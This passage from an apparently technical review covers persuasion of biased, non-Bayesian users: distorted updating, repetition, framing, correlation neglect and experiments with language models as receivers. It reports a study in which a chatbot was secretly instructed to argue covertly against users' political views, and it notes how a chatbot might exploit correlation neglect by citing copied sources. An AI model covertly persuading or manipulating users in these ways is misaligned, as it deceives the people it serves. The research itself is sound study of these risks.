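De Clippel and Zhang prove that senders have no general favourite among the rules whose distortion functions are one-to-one, meaning that different correct posteriors always lead to different beliefs. For any two different rules of this kind, there is a problem in which the sender prefers a user who follows the first and another in which he prefers a user who follows the second. Bayes' rule belongs to this class, so a Bayesian user is not always the easiest to persuade, nor always the hardest.

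The proof uses the fact that two users can hold the same belief based on different evidence. Suppose a judge in a civil case starts out 30% confident that the claimant is right. She rules for whichever side is more likely to be right and orders a settlement only if she is undecided. A Bayesian judge is undecided when the correct posterior is 50%, but a judge who moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior is undecided when it is 70%. Now suppose two senders want settlements in different cases.

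| What the sender gets from a settlement | Average per settlement, Bayesian judge | Average per settlement, judge who moves halfway |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if the claim is valid, −1.5 if not | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| −0.7 if the claim is valid, +1 if not | +0.15 | −0.19 |

The first sender can benefit from persuasion only when the judge is biased, and the second only when the judge is Bayesian. The general proof constructs such a pair of problems for any two updating rules.

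De Clippel and Zhang also give a less contrived example than settlements at exactly 50%. A manager is considering a venture that is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe, who gathers the information for her, gains 1 if he runs a good venture and loses 2 if he runs a bad one. She would assign a promising venture to Abe, but if she is more than 80% sure that it is good, she will give it to the bolder Bob. Abe therefore wants her to be confident, but no more than 80% sure. If she is Bayesian, his best report raises her belief to 80% with probability 5/8 and otherwise rules the venture out, for an average payoff of 1/4. If she moves only nine tenths of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, he can give evidence that would justify 83% without losing the job to Bob. He then runs fewer bad ventures and averages 3/10.

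In both examples the sender cares about the facts as well as the user's action. A sender who cares only about the action always does at least as well with a less conservative user as with a more conservative one, because he can produce in her every distribution of beliefs that he could produce in the more conservative user. The theorem means that replacing a Bayesian simulated user with a biased one doesn't automatically make a test for manipulation stricter.

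### Details that shouldn't matter

A sender facing a Bayesian user never needs more messages than there are actions, because he can use each message to recommend an action. De Clippel and Zhang show that he may need more if the user over- or underreacts to evidence and there are at least three states.

For example, a painting is equally likely to be by Smith, by Jones or by a forger. The dealer knows which, and always names one of the two artists who didn't paint it. If it is a forgery, he picks a name at random. A buyer will accept a risk of forgery of up to 25%. Hearing "it isn't by Smith" leaves a Bayesian at one third, since she was bound to hear something of the kind, and she declines. If the buyer overreacts with β = 2, the probability of a forgery falls to

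0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 20%

She buys, and would also have bought if the dealer had ruled out Jones. He sells every painting by telling her true things that have no bearing on whether it is a forgery. If he said "I recommend it" instead of either statement, her estimate would stay at one third and she would decline.

### When the bias depends on the stakes

Some people believe what they would like to be true. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, model a user who enjoys looking forward to a good outcome but finds it costly to depart from the correct posterior. She settles on the belief that gives her the best balance. If the woman deciding about the vaccine reasoned like this, she would accept whenever

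μ × e^(10ρ) + (1 − μ) × e^(−14ρ) ≥ 1

where μ is the correct probability that the vaccine is safe and ρ measures how wishful she is. With ρ = 0.05, she accepts from 44%, compared with 58% for a Bayesian. At her prior of 50%, she talks herself into believing that the vaccine is safe with a probability of 77%. A chatbot that wants her to accept has nothing left to do, while one that wants her to decline now has to find evidence of danger.

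In Augias and Barreto's model, wishful thinking generally makes it easier to persuade people to take a risk with a high possible payoff and harder to persuade them to be careful. They use this to explain why brokers can profit from selling risky investments to optimists. It may also explain why information campaigns for preventive treatments often disappoint. People are sure to bear the cost of the treatment, and they prefer to think they won't fall ill.

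### What time changes

A sender can gain by revealing evidence in steps to a biased user, but not to a Bayesian one. After the prosecutor's best single report clears a defendant, the judge who moves only halfway to the correct probability still gives guilt a 15% chance, although the evidence has ruled it out. The prosecutor can then order a second investigation that would accuse every guilty defendant and about 3% of innocent ones. An accusation would justify moving from 15% to 85%, so the judge moves to 50% and convicts. The prosecutor's conviction rate rises from 42.9% to 44.6%, and every additional person convicted is innocent.

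Azrieli and Das study users who never rule anything out and who eventually accept any conclusion if evidence for it keeps arriving. They prove that sequences of messages help the sender in every yes-or-no problem of this kind if and only if the user's prior always lies among the beliefs that a message could give her. Conservative users meet all these conditions. Persuasion still has a limit, because when the defendant is innocent, the judge's belief in guilt can't rise above 30% on average. The judge therefore convicts at most 60% of innocent defendants, and at most 72% of all defendants, however many messages the prosecutor sends.

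Sequences of messages also help the fundraiser from the second section, whose donor gives 100 dollars times her probability that the charity is effective. Suppose she starts at 50% and moves only halfway to the correct belief after each message. The fundraiser first reveals the truth. If the charity is ineffective, she falls to 25%, and he stops there. If it is effective, she rises to 75%, and he sends the proof again, which raises her to 87.5%. Her average donation is now 56.25 dollars instead of 50. With endless repetition it approaches 62.50 dollars, and Azrieli and Das found a plan that approaches 63.50. They show that no plan can raise the average above 75 dollars.

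Repetition can benefit the user when she and the sender want the same thing. A patient who moves only a fifth of the way to the correct posterior, and who must be two-thirds sure before agreeing to an operation, goes from 50% to 60% when her doctor gives her conclusive evidence. She agrees only after the doctor presents it again, which brings her to 68%.

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* shows that when users follow Grether's rule, a second step helps the prosecutor if α is below 1 and makes no difference otherwise, whatever the value of β. A judge with α below 1 neglects the base rate, so the judge's belief moves towards 50% with each message, even an empty one. With α = 1/2 and β = 1, the prosecutor convicts 76% of defendants with a single report, 87% if he sends one empty report first, 93% if he sends two, and almost all of them if he sends enough.

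*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* treats this extreme result as a possible reason to limit the number of steps or choose another rule. Researchers who simulate long conversations have the same problem, because a rule that describes people's reaction to one message reasonably well may make a simulated user far too gullible after a hundred. The result also depends on when the bias applies. Azrieli and Das note that if the user updates correctly at each step and distorts only her final belief, the sender gains nothing by sending evidence in steps.

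### Mistakes in choosing

A user can hold exactly the right belief and still choose the wrong action. Economists often model this with quantal response, in which better actions are likelier but not certain. For the judge, the probability of convicting at a belief μ is

P(convict) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(2μ − 1)))

The term 2μ − 1 is the expected advantage of convicting over acquitting, if a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The higher k is, the fewer mistakes she makes. With k = 10, she convicts half the time when her belief in guilt is 50%, 88% of the time when it is 60% and 98% of the time when it is 70%.

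The prosecutor's original investigation works badly on this judge. It raises her belief in guilt to exactly 50% in 600 of 1,000 cases, and she convicts in only 300 of them. He gets more convictions if he accuses 26% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. An accusation then raises her belief to 62%, and she convicts 92% of those he accuses, or 44% of all defendants. About 81% of her verdicts are correct, compared with 70% for a judge who never slips, because he has to give her better evidence to make up for her unreliability.

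In *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion*, Duboscq and de Gournay (2025) also find that, with this amount of noise, the prosecutor does worse than with a fully rational judge. More noise can reverse the result. If only 10% of defendants were guilty, a prosecutor could get a fully rational judge to convict at most 20% of all defendants, while a judge who tossed a coin would convict half.

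*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) proves more generally that, for yes-or-no decisions, the best rule for a sender who cares only about the user's action reveals at least as much to a less rational user as to a more rational one.

### A sender who doesn't know the bias

So far, the sender has known exactly what kind of user he faces. If he doesn't know how often she makes mistakes, Feng and colleagues show that he can treat her as fully rational and still get at least half of what he could get if he knew. This is because his persuasive message leaves her at worst undecided, so she does what he wants at least half the time. The guarantee requires him to reveal the unfavourable states separately rather than lump them together. It fails if his payoff depends on the facts, and then no rule guarantees him any fixed share of the best result.

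If the prosecutor is instead unsure whether the judge will update correctly, de Clippel and Zhang suggest that he leave a margin for error. If her belief might be off by up to 5 percentage points, he can aim for a correct posterior of 55% and be sure of convicting about 55% of defendants (0.3/0.55).

The prosecutor may also know which biases exist but not which judge has which. Suppose some judges are Bayesian and the others change their beliefs only half as much as a Bayesian would. A report that makes guilt 50% likely persuades only the Bayesians, while one that makes it 70% likely persuades every judge. The weaker report lets him accuse more defendants, but it works better for him only if more than five sevenths of the judges are Bayesian. Otherwise he sends everyone the stronger report, and the Bayesian judges get 87% of their verdicts right instead of 70%. They gain this accuracy because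 he also has to persuade the other judges, and they would lose it if he could learn each judge's bias before choosing his investigation.

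## What do framing and repetition add?

The fundraiser in the previous section raised a cautious donor's gifts by sending her the same proof again. Advertisers and campaigners also repeat themselves and choose their words carefully. Framing means describing the same facts in different words, and repetition means making the same claim again. Neither adds any facts, so a Bayesian user who recognizes this should normally ignore both. Real people respond to both, but how strongly depends heavily on the circumstances.

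### Why a known repeat counts for nothing

Suppose a chatbot shows the woman deciding about the vaccine a favourable headline, m₁, and later shows her the same headline again, m₂. Her odds that the vaccine is safe are then

P(safe | m₁, m₂) / P(dangerous | m₁, m₂) = [P(m₂ | m₁, safe) / P(m₂ | m₁, dangerous)] × [P(safe | m₁) / P(dangerous | m₁)]

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of the repeat. If the chatbot repeats a headline with probability r whether or not the vaccine is safe, this ratio is r / r = 1, so her belief stays at 60% however often she sees the headline. If she mistakes each copy for a new headline, twelve copies make her 99% sure.

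If a doctor tosses a coin to decide whether to say "90% of patients survive" or "10% of patients die", the choice of words has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives a Bayesian patient no evidence.

### When wording and repetition are evidence

Doctors don't choose their wording at random, so it can reveal what they think. Suppose doctors who favour an operation say "90% survive" rather than "10% die" four times out of five, and doctors who don't favour it do so two times out of five. A patient who starts out thinking there's a 50% chance that her doctor favours the operation should raise this to 67% if he mentions survival and lower it to 25% if he mentions death. Similarly, the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found in 2003 that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full.

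Repetition can also be informative. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that believing claims more readily when they are repeated is a sensible adaptation to a world in which most information is good. In their formal model, believing repeated claims more readily makes beliefs more accurate if a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes.

For example, suppose a user gives a claim even odds, and then a source that is right 80% of the time when it checks a claim endorses it. She is now 80% sure. When the source endorses the claim again, she thinks it is equally likely to have rechecked or to be just repeating itself. The second endorsement has a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises her belief to 86%. Agreement among several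 people is even stronger evidence if each of them checked separately.

These defences work only if the user is right about why the speaker chose those words or said something twice. A doctor who wants to sell the operation will always mention survival, so an informed patient learns nothing from his wording. A patient who thinks he talks like other doctors is a naive Bayesian user, and he can always move her belief to 67%.

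### Framing in experiments

In the best-known framing experiment, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the participants who read this description, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, and only 22% chose it.

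A user with fixed preferences could reasonably choose either programme, but she should choose the same one under both descriptions. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people. The effect appeared again but was about half as large.

It is less clear that participants were irrational. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. On that reading, the two groups did not receive the same facts. If the effect is a real response to wording, it seems to come from what people want rather than what they believe, since both groups knew the probabilities. A simulated user would then need preferences that depend on the description, because distorting her beliefs would not reproduce the effect.

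### Does repetition make claims seem true?

Psychologists call the effect of repetition on belief the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher and colleagues first reported it in 1977. They had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and repeated some of them from session to session. The students' ratings of the repeated statements rose each time, as much for false statements as for true ones.

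*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished. After a correction for this, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, so a typical repeated statement would get a higher rating than about 64% of new ones. In an earlier meta-analysis of studies up to 2006, the effect was between 0.39 and 0.53 standard deviations, depending on the comparison.

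The average hides large differences between studies.

| Studies in which participants | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Saw ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 |
| Saw news headlines | 0.17 |
| Only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 |
| Judged the truth of the statements at first | 0.10 |
| Got a sign at first that a statement was true | 0.70 |
| Got a sign at first that a statement was false | −0.18 |

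The figure of 0.10 is not clearly different from zero. The negative figure means repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. A plain label saying "false" or "disputed" had no reliable effect in the few studies that used one, but telling participants afterwards which statements were false worked much better.

Some of this fits the Bayesian defence, since a user who remembers that a claim was false should believe it less when it is repeated. But general warnings that some statements might be false made no significant difference, and the effect persists when researchers pay people for accuracy. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites studies in which the effect occurred even though participants knew that the source was unreliable, or knew enough to reject the statement, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal. *Repetition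 increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result for people with a firm view on a political question.

The usual explanation is that people find a repeated claim easier to process and take this ease as a sign of truth. It also explains why people rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read, even though the font is hardly ever evidence of whether a statement is true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* may explain why people treat ease as a sign of truth, but that doesn't mean the habit serves them well when someone else controls the repetition.

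#### Diminishing returns

Most experiments repeat a statement only once or twice. Hassan and Barber had 51 people rate how interesting they found 50 trivia statements, each shown one to nine times. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these statements and 50 new ones from 1 to 6. The familiar statements averaged 4.49 and the new ones 3.76. A second experiment used up to 27 repetitions.

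In both experiments, ratings rose with repetition, but the gains shrank quickly. The largest gain came when people encountered a statement for the second time. Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so each increase of the same size required many more repeats than the last.

Repetition can also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Readers tended to believe the claim more as it became familiar, but they also noticed that someone was trying to persuade them, which made them believe it less. An informed Bayesian user might also believe a repeated claim less if she thought that people with good evidence had less need to repeat themselves.

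### Counting the same source twice

A user may not recognize a repeated message because it reaches her through several sources. Ten newspapers can carry one agency's report, and ten accounts can belong to one campaign. A user with correlation neglect treats these sources as independent.

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people give too much weight to a repeated signal in an experiment published in 2019. Participants estimated an unknown number. Some saw four independent signals. Others saw one of those signals and three reports, each of which averaged it with one of the remaining signals. If the shared signal is 100 and the others are 20, 40 and 40, the reports are 60, 70 and 70. The four original signals average 50, but someone who averages the 100 with the three reports gets 75, because the shared signal then has a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4.

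Many participants made this mistake, although most of them could do the arithmetic. Drawing their attention to the shared signal changed their answers considerably. Their main difficulty was therefore noticing the overlap, which is easier in a laboratory than on social media.

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, work out how far a sender can exploit such a user. The user is a naive Bayesian. She knows how reliable each message is on its own and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she can be exploited because she always assumes that the messages are independent.

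Suppose the prosecutor from the second section sends the judge m copies of one report, and she takes them for m separate investigations. The report accuses every guilty defendant and a share x of the innocent ones. Each accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1/x, so the judge multiplies her odds of guilt by (1/x)^m. She starts at odds of 3 to 7 and convicts at even odds, so the prosecutor can set

x = (3/7)^(1/m)

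| Copies of the report | Innocent defendants accused | All defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| 10 | 92% | 94% | 36% |

With enough copies of a report, the judge convicts nearly everyone. The prosecutor makes each report nearly worthless and relies on the judge to count every copy as separate evidence. A judge who knew that the ten reports were copies would raise her probability of guilt only from 30% to 32% after reading them.

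A sender who wants the user to be wrong whatever the truth is can mislead her at most half the time with copies alone. A message can't point to "dangerous" if it appears more often when the vaccine is safe than when it is dangerous, because the user would then take it as evidence that the vaccine is safe.

Levy and colleagues show that the sender can do better by making some of the messages disagree. Suppose three laboratories report on the vaccine, and the user knows that each is right two thirds of the time. If the vaccine is safe, the sender arranges for all three to say so half the time. The other half of the time, one says "safe" and two say "dangerous". He does the reverse if the vaccine is dangerous. Each laboratory is still right two thirds of the time, but whenever they split, the user sides with the majority and becomes 67% sure of the falsehood. He therefore misleads her half the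 time with only three messages. With a single laboratory, he could make her that sure of the falsehood only a third of the time. If she understood the arrangement, she would always learn the truth, because she would know that the majority was wrong whenever the laboratories split.

With ten laboratories that are each right 60% of the time, the sender can mislead her two thirds of the time. Levy and colleagues prove that as the number of messages grows, he can bring her as close as he likes to any belief he chooses for each state of the world, with a probability approaching 1. Bayes plausibility no longer limits him, because she is wrong about how often each combination of messages occurs.

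They describe this as a worst case. The sender needs many messages, full control over how the messages are related, and a user who never suspects that they are related. This would be hard for a single chatbot to arrange in its own voice, though it might do so by citing ten web pages that all draw on one source.

Neglecting a connection can even protect the user if the connection is between facts rather than messages. In an example from *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025), a company cares only whether a project is profitable, and its consultant cares only whether it is sustainable. Sustainable projects are profitable more often than others, but the company doesn't know this. The consultant therefore has to make her recommendations more informative about profit, and the company decides correctly 75.8% of the time instead of 70%. With other probabilities, the same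 ignorance would harm the company.

### Products that look better than they are

A sender may also be able to manipulate a user with an attractive surface, which Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) call glossiness in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. Their examples include mobile games with sophisticated graphics that let new players win early. In their model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products and sets the price. Each product is either good, worth 1 per unit of time, or bad, worth 0. The user can't observe this value directly, but a bad product eventually produces bad news, such as a fault. Some bad products are glossy at first, and they produce no bad news while the gloss lasts.

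The user knows that gloss exists. Let μ be her probability that a product is good, and λ her probability that it is still glossy if it is bad. Bad news about a bad product without gloss arrives at rate γ, and gloss wears off at rate ρ. While she uses the product and hears nothing bad, Bayes' rule gives

dμ/dt = γ μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)

dλ/dt = λ[γ(1 − λ) − ρ]

μ rises when no news arrives, but more slowly if the user suspects gloss. The platform charges her μ, the most she will pay.

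Unlike the user, the platform knows which products are glossy, because it has watched similar customers use them. In the model only bad products are glossy, so the platform also knows that these are bad. She is again a naive Bayesian user, because she doesn't realize that the platform has this information and so learns nothing from what it chooses to offer her.

Suppose she gives each product a 50% chance of being good, half of all bad products start out glossy, and a bad product without gloss takes a month on average to produce bad news. If gloss lasts practically forever, a glossy product never disappoints her. Her belief that it is good rises to 59% after one month and 64% after two, and approaches 67%, so the platform can charge more and more for a worthless product. A product without gloss has a two-thirds chance of being good, but it might produce bad news that ends the sales, so the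 platform prefers to offer the glossy one.

If gloss wears off almost immediately, a glossy product will soon produce bad news and the platform will lose the sale. The platform does better by offering the product without gloss, and the user at first pays 0.5 for something worth 0.67 on average. Without its special knowledge, the platform would charge her exactly what the product was worth on average, and she would neither gain nor lose. The platform's knowledge therefore helps her when gloss is brief, although it harms her when gloss lasts.

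Offering more products can make the user worse off. In the example, each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, so at least one is glossy 44% of the time with two products and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding another product lowers the user's welfare when gloss is long-lasting and there are enough products that look about equally promising.

The harm depends on the user's false model of the platform. If she expected it to offer the product she thought best, she could treat any other offer as a sign of manipulation, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that the platform could not then use its information. Telling people this may not be enough, because Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of the research, calls it unclear whether such information can significantly change what users do.

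### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These results suggest that a chatbot could shift opinions by slipping the same message into many conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the topic came up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and some had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

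| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift is not statistically significant, but the shift in the broader measure of attitudes is. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

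Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for this, they estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who encountered the argument because of the secret instructions. Rarity thus explains about a factor of two of the difference, but the open conversation was still five times as effective after the adjustment.

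The covert messages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People took the final survey immediately after the open conversation, while the last covert message might have come weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the survey, the estimated effect of encountering it was 0.14, though they may differ from the rest in other ways.

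The experiment is a weak test of repetition because participants had few persuasive conversations. Even the third whose earlier chats had offered the most openings averaged only 1.87, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. The extra exposure produced no larger effect, but this doesn't tell us what fifty conversations would do. The experiment gives more direct evidence about whether a chatbot can have many persuasive conversations with someone without being obvious. Even at this low exposure, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to go on using it.

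Open conversations may work better because they contain more information. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The paper attributes this advantage to how much information the systems could supply quickly. Coached experts could match an AI that was restricted to human speed and message length.

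### What a simulator should assume about repetition

The table below compares three simulated users who start at 50% and go to 60% when they first hear a claim. One recognizes repeats, and another counts every copy as new evidence. Each repeat moves the third user less than the last, and her odds after hearing the claim n times are (1 + n)^0.585. The shape of her curve roughly follows Hassan and Barber's results, but the size of the first step is only for illustration.

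| Times she has heard the claim | Recognizes repeats | Counts every copy | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 12 | 60% | 99% | 82% |
| 27 | 60% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 100 | 60% | over 99.9% | 94% |

A simulated user who counts every copy of a message as new evidence is a reasonable model of someone who sees one story from many apparently separate sources, but she is far too gullible to represent someone who hears the same thing from one chatbot. A system trained on her would learn to rely on repetition, and developers might then guard against nagging but miss persuasion through long, informative arguments. Even a user who gives each repeat less weight probably changes her mind too much, because the formula leaves out forgetting and irritation at hearing the same thing a hundred times.

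Researchers who use a language model as the simulated user still have to choose how repetition affects that user, because they choose the model. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) reported an illusory truth effect in a language model, but according to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), the effects of repetition in simulated social media depend on which model plays the users.

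A simulation also has to specify how often the user receives the message. If the chatbot can raise the subject it is promoting in every round and the user can neither object nor leave, the simulation leaves out the main obstacle that Velez and colleagues found. It would be better to estimate separately how often the chatbot gets a chance to raise the subject, how much one message moves the user, how fast the effect fades and how likely the user is to notice and stop listening. Small effects still matter at scale, since a shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close election.

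## Do people and language models behave like Bayesian users?

To judge whether a message moved someone too far, researchers need to know how far it would have moved a Bayesian. They rarely know this for a real conversation. In a laboratory, they can fix the prior, the payoffs and the sender's options, and calculate how a Bayesian would respond.

### People respond to commitment, but some senders waste it

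In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego (2019) had people play both roles in a version of the prosecutor's game. As in Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the sender's announced signalling rule applied only with a known probability. Otherwise, the message came from a rule he chose secretly after learning the facts. The experimenters varied this probability and what the sender could say. Some senders could say anything, while others could only tell the truth or stay silent.

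For the prosecutor and judge from the second section, the theory predicts these conviction rates:

| | Prosecutor can say anything | Prosecutor can only tell the truth or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0%, because the judge learns nothing | 30%, because the judge learns everything |
| Full commitment | 60% | 60% |

Without commitment, a prosecutor who can't lie will prove guilt whenever he can, so the judge takes silence as a sign of innocence. With full commitment, he can promise to stay silent about every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and to prove the rest innocent. The judge is then just willing to convict when he stays silent. More commitment should therefore make a sender more informative if he can lie and less informative if he can't.

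On average, participants reacted in the predicted directions. Senders who could lie revealed more in their announced rules than in their secret ones, and senders who couldn't lie did the reverse. Receivers gave more weight to the announced rule when it was more likely to apply. But under full commitment, where both groups of senders should have conveyed the same amount of information, those who could lie conveyed too little and those who couldn't conveyed too much.

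Lizzeri and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders act as if they had no commitment. Such a sender announces that he will always say "guilty", which tells the receiver nothing, or, if he can't lie, that he will prove guilt whenever possible, which reveals everything. A dislike of lying would not explain the gap, since it would make senders who can lie more informative than predicted. Receivers in earlier experiments also made mistakes. They trusted claims that senders were free to invent, and were not suspicious enough when senders withheld facts they could have proved.

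### Misreading the sender and misjudging the odds

A receiver who accepts a bad offer may have misunderstood why the sender showed her certain evidence, or miscalculated what that evidence meant. In *Disentangling Probabilistic and Strategic Errors*, Geng and Guan separate these two errors by asking for the receiver's beliefs at several points in the game.

The receiver decides whether to accept an offer that pays her 15 if a hidden box is red and 6 if it is blue. Rejecting it pays 10, so she should accept if she thinks the chance of red is at least 4/9 (about 44%). The persuader gains whenever she accepts, and gains most if the box is blue. He chooses how accurate a test of the box's colour will be, and she sees both his choice and the test result. In one version, he also secretly sets the chance of a red box at 20% or 60%, and chooses between a perfect test and one that is right 75% of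 the time.

In theory, a persuader who has set the chance of a red box at 60% will choose the perfect test, so choosing the weaker test is a sign that he has set it at 20%. If the weaker test comes out red, the receiver's belief that the box is red should rise only to 3/7, or 43%, and she should reject the offer. If she ignores what his choice of test implies and starts from 40%, the same result raises her belief to 67% and she accepts.

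The game had four versions, which differed in how accurate the tests were and in whether the persuader set the odds or only saw the colour. When the weaker test came out red, between 52% and 70% of receivers accepted, although the theory predicts that nobody would. These figures come from a group that made choices without reporting beliefs, but the main group chose similarly. Otherwise, receivers behaved much as predicted. Between 86% and 97% accepted when the more accurate test came out red, and at most 11% accepted after a blue result.

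The reported beliefs show that receivers made both kinds of error. Measured by Grether's rule, they gave their existing beliefs only 0.17 to 0.47 of the Bayesian weight, and the test result 0.60 to 0.88. They also inferred too little from the persuader's choice of test. For most receivers, neither error was more than ten times the other, which Geng and Guan call comparable in size. The error about the persuader was larger for a majority of receivers.

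The two errors were largely unrelated, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.19. Participants who had taken a statistics course followed Bayes' rule more closely but understood persuaders no better. Guan's *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, apparently an earlier version of the study, concludes that a theory of persuasion needs to include both errors but can mostly ignore how they interact. A simulated population should therefore include some people who calculate well but trust too easily, and others who calculate poorly but judge persuaders well.

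The experiment may exaggerate how badly receivers understood persuaders, because the real persuaders did not follow the theory. In the group that only made choices, persuaders chose the 75% test 387 times, and in 139 of those cases the chance of a red box was 60%. A receiver who knew this would be about 61% sure that the box was red after a red result, and should accept. The same calculation favours accepting in three of the four versions. When Geng and Guan also measured the errors against what persuaders actually did, the error about the persuader was smaller, but the two errors were still comparable by their definition.

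### People do allow for a hidden agenda

In other experiments, people do take the sender's motives into account. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The chatbot persuaded people less if they had first read a short message saying it was biased against their party. An informed user would also be persuaded less, but the experiment doesn't show whether people discounted the chatbot's claims by the right amount.

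Suspicion can even make a favourable argument backfire. Suppose a prosecutor finds a strong witness for 80% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones, and otherwise offers a vague hint that sounds mildly incriminating. A judge who knows this infers from the hint that he found no strong witness, and her belief in guilt falls from 30% to 12.5%. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) explains real cases of this effect with a model of listeners who allow for a speaker's hidden agenda.

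People also seem to grasp something like Bayes plausibility when they think about others. In Agranov and Detkova's *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (2025), participants expected that new evidence would not, on average, shift the beliefs of someone who shared their prior. If the other person had a different prior, they expected information to bring that person closer to their own view, as Kartik and colleagues' theorem predicts. But they distinguished too little between good and poor information.

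### Telling a language model to be Bayesian

A language model that plays the receiver in a persuasion game is not necessarily a Bayesian user. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built games in which one model argues for a claim, such as one from an online debate, and the receiver rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7. They chose language models as receivers partly because earlier work had found that these models approximate Bayesian inference.

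The strongest sender they tested, DeepSeek-R1, raised a small Llama model's average rating by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. It raised a small Mistral model's average rating by 1.48 points with one message. The sender's measured persuasiveness with one message therefore differed by a factor of about six depending on the receiver.

An informed Bayesian whose rating matched her belief would not expect an advocate for the claim to raise that rating on average. Some of the rise could be legitimate if the claims were better supported than the receivers had assumed, but that would hardly explain why one receiver moved so much further than another. To check realism, 45 people read 149 transcripts and found the receiver's changes of mind reasonable in direction and size. These readers did not compare the changes with Bayes' rule, and Cheng and You acknowledge that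 their receivers are not perfectly rational.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested the instruction more directly. They divided historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence. A model acting as the court then received the same evidence in one of two orders. The order shouldn't affect a Bayesian's final belief, but it affected all six models, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

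Two models could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still reach different verdicts on the same evidence. The rule doesn't specify how probable a witness's statement would be if the defendant were innocent, so each model has to supply its own likelihoods. After hearing the strongest third of the prosecution's case, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted 55.5% of defendants and Llama-3.3-70B convicted 84.9%, although both had instructions to be Bayesian.

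Models can also respond to a formula without following it. When the prompt told GPT-5 to move only halfway from its prior to the correct posterior, its conviction rate on this evidence fell from 87% to 26%. The rate should not have changed, because the prior was 50% and moving halfway from there leaves the belief on the same side of 50% as the correct posterior. A court that considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad should convict whenever the probability of guilt is above 50%. GPT-5 may have required more certainty before convicting, or treated the formula as a general request to be careful.

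### Training receivers to follow a formula

Cheng and colleagues also trained three small models to follow such formulas, rewarding them for reporting probabilities close to those the formulas gave. On unfamiliar settings of the formulas, the average error fell by 26.5%. The Llama model's average error, for example, fell from 24 to 17.5 percentage points, which is still large.

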